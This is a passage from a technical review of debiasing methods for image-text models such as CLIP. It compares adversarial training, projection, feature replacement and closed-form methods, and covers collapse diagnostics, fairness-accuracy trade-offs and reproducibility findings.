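|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The fourth embedding is nearly constant but has the highest possible effective rank, so both measurements are needed.

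Some versions of effective rank skip subtracting the mean embedding. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports one version with the subtraction and one without. If every embedding is the same long vector plus a little random noise, subtracting the mean leaves only the noise, and the effective rank is high. Without the subtraction, the shared vector dominates and the effective rank is close to 1.

In *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, Dinh and Vo (2026) also track the cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings. They treat falling effective rank, rising similarity and a shrinking spread of similarities as signs of collapse.

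A high effective rank doesn't show that a representation is useful, since random noise has one too. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and recommended comparing ranks only between runs of the same method. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested 260 vision models on six datasets and found rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.46 between effective rank and a linear classifier's accuracy. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) warns that a high-rank matrix in a language model can resemble one in an untrained model.

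Comparing the same model before and after debiasing is most informative. LEACE needs to remove at most one dimension to hide a binary attribute, such as gender, from linear classifiers. If the representation's effective rank falls from 100 to 50, training has probably removed much more than gender.

### Check that scores vary across images and queries

The scores from a model like CLIP form a table with a row for each image and a column for each query. If a column is constant, the scores can't rank the images for that query, and a constant row doesn't show which query fits that image.

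Variation in both directions still isn't enough. Compare two models:

| Photograph | Model 1, "dog" | Model 1, "cat" | Model 2, "dog" | Model 2, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Cat | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Model 2's scores vary across images and queries, but it ranks the dog first for both queries and labels both photographs "dog". What it lacks is the interaction, the part of each score that depends on the particular pairing:

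$$s_{ij} - \bar s_{i\cdot} - \bar s_{\cdot j} + \bar s$$

Here s_ij is the score of image i on query j, and the bars mark the row, column and overall averages. The interaction is ±0.05 everywhere in model 1 and zero in model 2.

Evaluators should also measure the spread of scores separately among men and among women. If scores differ between the genders but hardly at all within them, the model retains almost no information except gender. MaxSkew can't distinguish such a model from one that sorts people by gender but also retains a lot of other information about each person.

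### Plot fairness against usefulness

A single run at one adversary weight shows little about a method. Cerrato and colleagues used 11 fairness weights and 15 random splits of the data. Han and colleagues found that with a single adversary, the gap in true positive rates averaged 13.0 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8. They also found that a weight above about 16 could make the model more biased.

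A plot of accuracy against parity gap should include the original model and a model that gives everyone the same answer. Every point on the straight line between them can be reached without further training, by giving each person the constant answer with probability q and the original model's answer otherwise. This multiplies the parity gap by 1 − q and moves accuracy a fraction q of the way to the constant model's. A debiasing method is worth using only if it does better than this mixture.

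On the Adult data, Beutel and colleagues' ordinary classifier had 82% accuracy and a parity gap of 19.1 points. Always answering "no" has 76% accuracy and no gap. Mixing the two to get a gap of 12.7 points would give about 80% accuracy, which is what Fairlearn's tuned adversarial model achieved at that gap. The two models came from different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that adversarial training did little better than the mixture.

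Zhao and Gordon's classifier with an adversary weight of 5 passes this test easily. Its summed error was 0.295, while a mixture with the same parity gap would have a summed error of 0.398.

### Check whether any group does worse

Tan and colleagues require "fairness without harm", meaning that no group's average loss may be higher than under an ordinary, carefully tuned classifier. A constant representation fails this test if any group's average loss is lower under the ordinary classifier.

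They tested 13 methods on up to seven image datasets. The table shows how many datasets fell into each category for three of the methods, judged on test data.

| Method | Both groups better | Gap narrowed by lowering the better-off group | Both groups worse | Better-off group gained, other group lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image changes during training | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LAFTR (adversarial) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
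| Direct penalty on group differences | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Parity scores alone would not show a loss of accuracy. On CelebA, a method called MCDP raised the parity score from 67 to 93, but accuracy fell from about 84% to 77% for the worse-off group and from about 91% to 85% for the other.

The no-harm rule can also reject a good fair representation. When base rates differ, parity forces some errors, so even the most accurate classifier that satisfies parity may do worse than an ordinary one for some group. The rule suits the aim of equal accuracy better than the aim of removing S.

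### A guarantee that a constant satisfies

The method in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a maximum parity gap ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it either returns a representation that keeps the gap within ε for every possible classifier and task, or returns "No Solution Found".

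The method first learns a candidate representation on most of the training data and trains a separate adversary to predict S from it. It then runs the adversary on data held back from both steps and computes a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often the adversary outputs "yes". If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, the method returns the representation.

A constant representation passes this test for any ε and δ because the adversary makes the same prediction for everyone, so the estimated difference is zero and the interval has zero width. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would also satisfy the guarantee, though Luo and colleagues note that it would be useless.

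The guarantee therefore covers fairness but not usefulness. The first step discourages collapse by training a variational autoencoder to model the inputs well while staying within the fairness limit. This objective is a retention loss, and it does not guarantee a minimum accuracy on later tasks.

In experiments with δ = 0.1 and 20 training sets per setting, the method exceeded the limit at most 10% of the time and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Its AUC tended to be higher than that of other methods that reliably stayed within the limit. However, twenty runs are a coarse check, because a method with a 25% chance of exceeding the limit on each run would have about a 9% chance of exceeding it no more than twice.

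The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate with a trained network. If a stronger classifier finds more information about S, the true parity gap could exceed ε. A similar test on held-out data could set a minimum for usefulness by requiring the confidence interval for AUC on a chosen task to lie above 50%.

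## Do methods without an adversary avoid the problem?

Removing the adversary prevents label flipping and training cycles, but it doesn't rule out the trivial solution, because any penalty that measures only how much R depends on S is zero when R is constant. Some methods without an adversary therefore still need a retention term. Others restrict changes to a part of the embedding chosen in advance, which is safer because a badly chosen weight cannot destroy the rest.

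### Penalties in place of an adversary

Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, freeze CLIP and learn two functions, one that transforms its image vectors and one that transforms its text vectors. They measure dependence with a formula instead of a network:

$$\text{Dep}(R,S) = \sum_j \sum_\beta \text{Cov}^2\big(R_j,\ \beta(S)\big)$$

R_j is the j-th number in the new vector, and β runs over a set of functions that can approximate any function of S. With subscripts for image and text, the two functions maximize

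$$\text{Dep}(R_I,Y) - \tau_I\,\text{Dep}(R_I,S) + \text{Dep}(R_T,Y) - \tau_T\,\text{Dep}(R_T,S) + \tau_z\,\text{Dep}(R_I,R_T)$$

The terms with Y keep information about the target label, and the last term keeps images aligned with their texts. A constant representation scores zero on all five terms, so any representation with a positive total scores higher.

As with an adversary, whether the representation collapses depends on the weight τ. In the earlier example, where Y and S agree for 80% of people, setting R equal to Y and coding every variable as −1 or 1 gives Dep(R,Y) = 1 and Dep(R,S) = 0.6² = 0.36. Without the alignment term, a constant R scores better than R = Y once τ exceeds 2.78.

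The main advantage is that each optimization step has an exact solution. The algorithm fixes one function, solves for the best choice of the other, and then switches, so it doesn't have to train against an adversary that keeps changing. If the data has no labels, the algorithm starts from CLIP's predictions of Y and S. It updates the predictions of Y after each round but keeps the original predictions of S, because the debiased vectors contain less and less information about S. Dehdashtian and colleagues report that the method trains 4 to 10 times faster than existing ones.

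They also state that Dep = 0 implies independence, but the formula doesn't support this. For a binary attribute, Dep is zero whenever both groups have the same average R. If R is 0 for every man and either −1 or 1 with equal probability for every woman, Dep is zero but R reveals gender completely.

FairCLIP, another method from 2024, fine-tunes CLIP on its contrastive loss plus a penalty on the Sinkhorn distance, which roughly measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The penalty compares the similarity scores of matching image-text pairs in each group with those in the whole batch. It would be zero if all scores were equal, so only the contrastive loss discourages collapse.

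*On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) repeats FairCLIP's main experiment, which uses eye scans and clinical notes from 10,000 patients. CLIP has to detect glaucoma by comparing each scan with two short descriptions. The table shows averages over three runs, with race as the protected attribute.

| Training | AUC, original paper | Parity gap, original paper | AUC, reproduction | Parity gap, reproduction |
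|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 67.8% | 15.4 points | 70.1% | 8.8 points |
| FairCLIP | 70.2% | 6.1 points | 66.3% | 11.8 points |

The reproduced parity gaps had standard deviations of about 6 or 7 points, so they don't show that FairCLIP increases unfairness. But they don't support the original claim either.

The penalty did reduce the distance it measures, which for Asian patients was about 4,782 after ordinary fine-tuning and 29 after FairCLIP. Bakker and colleagues conclude that a smaller distance does not necessarily mean fairer predictions. One likely reason is that the penalty applies to the score between each scan and its own notes, while the diagnosis depends on the difference between the scan's scores for "A photo of glaucoma" and "A photo of non-glaucoma". The distances also fell for gender, which this run did not target. Bakker and colleagues suggest overlap between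 the groups as a cause, but the distances would also fall if all the scores had moved closer together, which would be a mild form of collapse.

The released FairCLIP code also differed from the published description and used the test data to choose the best model. A version that followed the description did not consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning either.

### Removing named directions

Projection removes only directions that someone has specified. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* finds these directions from text alone, using prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". A projection matrix P₀ removes these directions from a query's vector and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

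Because a few prompts describe an attribute imperfectly, the method then calibrates the matrix on N pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". It chooses the matrix P that minimizes

$$\|P-P_0\|^2 + \frac{\kappa}{N}\sum_{(i,j)}\|Pz_i - Pz_j\|^2$$

where z_i and z_j are the vectors of a pair and κ is a weight. The pair term alone would allow collapse, because P = 0 turns every text into the same zero vector. Keeping P close to P₀ prevents that. However large κ gets, the exact solution removes at most one extra direction per pair, so a few pairs can't empty a space with 512 dimensions.

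Calibration made a large difference on Waterbirds, a dataset where most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. With a small CLIP model, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 39.6% originally, 48.1% with P₀ and 74.0% with the calibrated matrix. Gender skew on FairFace fell from 0.206 to 0.102 for ViT-B/32, but only from 0.206 to 0.200 for the larger ViT-L/14.

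### Replacing selected numbers

SFID, the rival to DeAR from Jung and colleagues, overwrites 50 of the numbers in each embedding:

1. Train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict gender from the frozen embeddings.
2. Pick the 50 numbers that contribute most to its predictions.
3. Find photographs for which the forest's confidence is at most 70%, and average each of the 50 numbers over them.
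4. Put these averages into every new embedding.

All embeddings then share the same 50 values, so this part has collapsed by design. The remaining values don't change, so the embeddings can't collapse completely.

The choice of replacement values affects both recall and gender skew. In a test with XVLM, another image-text model, the right photograph came first for 81.4% of captions before the edit. This fell to 73.8% with the averages, 71.6% with zeros and 68.3% with random noise. Gender skew in the top 100 fell from 0.446 to 0.041 with the averages and to 0.223 with zeros, and did not change with noise. Even with the averages, this limited edit lowered recall by 7.6 points.

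### How projection can increase other biases

CLIP compares the directions of vectors, so removing one component makes the others count for more. *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can strengthen biases nobody was looking for.

Suppose a query's vector has length 1 and contains a component of length 0.6 related to whether a photograph was taken indoors. Removing that component leaves a vector of length 0.8, and scaling it back to length 1 multiplies everything left by 1.25. If the query's similarity to Labradors was 0.10 higher than its similarity to pit bulls, the difference is now 0.125. This assumes that the breed directions are perpendicular to the removed directions. Otherwise, the bias can go up or down.

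Their alternative, WRING, keeps the vector's length:

1. Average the image embeddings of each group, such as indoor and outdoor photographs, to get one direction per group.
2. Split the query's vector v into Pv, the part that lies in the space spanned by these directions, and the rest.
3. Find the vector w of length 1 in that space that is equally similar to every group's direction.
4. Replace Pv with a vector of the same length that points along w:

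$$v' = v - Pv + \|Pv\|\,w$$

WRING turns each vector by its own angle until the part inside the group space points along w. Gerych and colleagues call this a rotation, but unlike a single rotation of the whole space, it can't be reversed. If the groups are men and women, queries such as "a man" and "a woman" lose most of what distinguishes them inside the group space, though nothing outside it can collapse.

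The amplification factor of 1.25 is the same for every image, so it can't change the order of search results for a single query. It matters when a program compares scores across queries, as in zero-shot classification, where each class description may get a different factor.

In image-search tests, projection changed untargeted biases more than WRING did. These tests alone don't show that projection amplified them, because the measure was absolute change, which counts reductions as well as increases.

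Another test gives clearer evidence of side effects. Gerych and colleagues debiased CLIP for gender and had it identify hair color in CelebA, then looked at accuracy gaps for four attributes:

| Method | Accuracy, worst gender group | Gender gap | Age gap | Skin-tone gap | Nose-shape gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 72.8% | 17.0 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| FairerCLIP | 84.8% | 11.7 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
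| Projection | 78.9% | 11.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| WRING | 80.6% | 9.2 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 5.2 |

All three methods narrowed the gender gap and widened the other three gaps. FairerCLIP helped the worst-performing gender group the most, but it also widened the other gaps the most, despite its retention terms. WRING did better than projection on age and nose shape, but worse on skin tone.

### Removing only part of the bias

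Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, point out that the vector for "a male doctor" contains "doctor" as well as "male", so projecting it out removes useful meaning. They use the difference between male and female versions instead:

1. Have a language model write several versions of the query for each gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor", and average the vectors for each gender.
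2. Take the difference between the two averages as the gender direction.
3. Split the embedding into a component along that direction, of length a, and a perpendicular rest, of length b.
4. Shrink the gender component to length t and stretch the rest so that the total length is still 1, where

$$t = \frac{E - b\sqrt{E^2-a^2}}{E^2+b^2}, \qquad E = a + \frac{1-b}{a}$$

This t balances the remaining gender component against the loss of similarity to the original vector, each measured as a share of its worst value. The printed optimization problem omits this scaling, but the solution includes it. When a = 0.6, t is about 0.24, and the new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the original. Removing the component completely would lower the similarity to 0.80. When a is small, the formula leaves about 38% of the component in place, so debiasing is always partial.

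The guarantee limits how far an image-text score can move. If V is the similarity an embedding loses, the score changes by at most

$$\sqrt{2V_{\text{image}}} + \sqrt{2V_{\text{text}}}$$

With a = 0.1 for both, each V is about 0.0019 and the limit is 0.12. This rules out total collapse when the original embeddings are well spread out, because each one moves by only about 0.06. But CLIP's scores for competing classes often differ by less than 0.12, so accuracy could still fall. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover measures such as recall.

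Partial removal worked well in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. In a test on five difficult prompts, the model without debiasing showed the specified gender in 75.4% of pictures. Full projection lowered this to 53.4%, while the closed-form method lowered it only to 74.6%. The two methods reduced the gender imbalance for neutral prompts by almost the same amount.

### Debiasing only some queries

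A search for "a smart person" may need debiasing when a search for "a bicycle" doesn't. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) briefly retrain one of CLIP's encoders for each query and then restore its original weights, so damage can't build up across queries.

The retraining reward depends on a gate, which compares the best match's similarity to the query with its average similarity to a set of attribute examples, such as prompts that name a gender. If the difference is below 0.02, the retraining rewards both a good match and a balanced mix of groups. Otherwise it rewards only a good match.

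The next table shows why the gate matters. The skew figures appear to be for age on UTKFace. The original CLIP had a skew of 0.421 and an ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%.

| What the retraining rewards | MaxSkew@1000 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good matches only | 0.604 | 70.4% |
| Balance for every query | 0.149 | 54.0% |
| Balance only when the gate calls for it | 0.151 | 70.4% |

Rewarding balance for every query produced almost the same skew as using the gate, but accuracy was about 16 points lower. Most of the accuracy gain over the original CLIP came from a larger CLIP model that supplied the reward for good matches. In a gender test with a reward model of the same size, accuracy rose only to 68.7%.

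The gate triggered debiasing on 99.9% of UTKFace queries and 0.1% of ImageNet queries, but telling face searches from object classification is an easy test. On FACET, the gate sometimes failed when prominent objects in the best match outweighed the demographic cues. The method is also slow. Han and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds per query for the original CLIP, compared with 111 for the method when the gate skipped debiasing and 467 when it triggered debiasing.

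### Direct comparisons with adversarial methods

Jung and colleagues compared SFID with DeAR, and Lian and colleagues compared several methods with Berg and colleagues' prompts. The table shows their results for gender on Flickr30K. Skew covers the top 100 results for ViT-B/32 and the top 1,000 for ViT-L/14, so only rows with the same model are comparable.

| CLIP model | Method | Adversary? | Gender skew | Top-five recall |
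|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | Original | – | 0.172 | 83.1% |
| ViT-B/32 | DeAR | Yes | 0.139 | 83.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | SFID | No | 0.074 | 82.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | Original | – | 0.203 | 91.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Berg and colleagues' prompts | Yes | 0.129 | 87.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | SFID | No | 0.136 | 86.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | FairerCLIP | No | 0.122 | 87.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | Calibrated projection | No | 0.143 | 85.3% |
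| ViT-L/14 | Closed-form method | No | 0.118 | 90.4% |

None of these models collapsed. Berg and colleagues' prompts did slightly better than SFID and calibrated projection on both measures, so dropping the adversary does not in itself improve results. The closed-form method had the best results. It also beat the prompts on COCO, another set of captioned photographs, with a skew of 0.101 and a recall of 81.1%, compared with their 0.128 and 77.2%.

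SFID's advantage over DeAR is less consistent than it appears in the table. When XVLM identified people's occupations, the gap between men and women was smaller with SFID than with DeAR (9.9 versus 11.3 points), but accuracy was also lower (53.7% versus 56.3%).

Both comparisons come from papers that propose a competing method, and the adversarial method may have needed more tuning than it received. The recall figures for the prompts also conflict with Berg and colleagues' results, in which joint training raised recall on Flickr. The two set-ups probably differed in the model or the training data.

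### Is an adversary still worth using?

An adversary can detect patterns that simpler methods miss. In the FairerCLIP example, where men and women have the same average R, a projection based on averages would remove nothing, but a small network with one hidden layer could still identify everyone's gender. An adversary also needs only labelled examples, while projection needs someone to describe the attribute in words or find its direction in the embeddings. This matters when the clues are hard to name, such as a combination of clothing, pose and background.

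The advantage holds only if the adversary keeps up with the encoder, and the earlier tests with newly trained classifiers show it often doesn't. Jung and colleagues also object that adversarial training depends heavily on precise tuning. Lian and colleagues found no systematic fairness advantage for methods that train an extra network, with or without an adversary, over methods that don't.

For a single well-defined attribute such as gender, it therefore makes sense to start with a limited edit, such as the closed-form method or LEACE, and then use a nonlinear classifier to check the finished embeddings for remaining traces. Detecting such traces is an adversary's main strength, and here it carries no risk of collapse because the classifier's gradients never reach the encoder.
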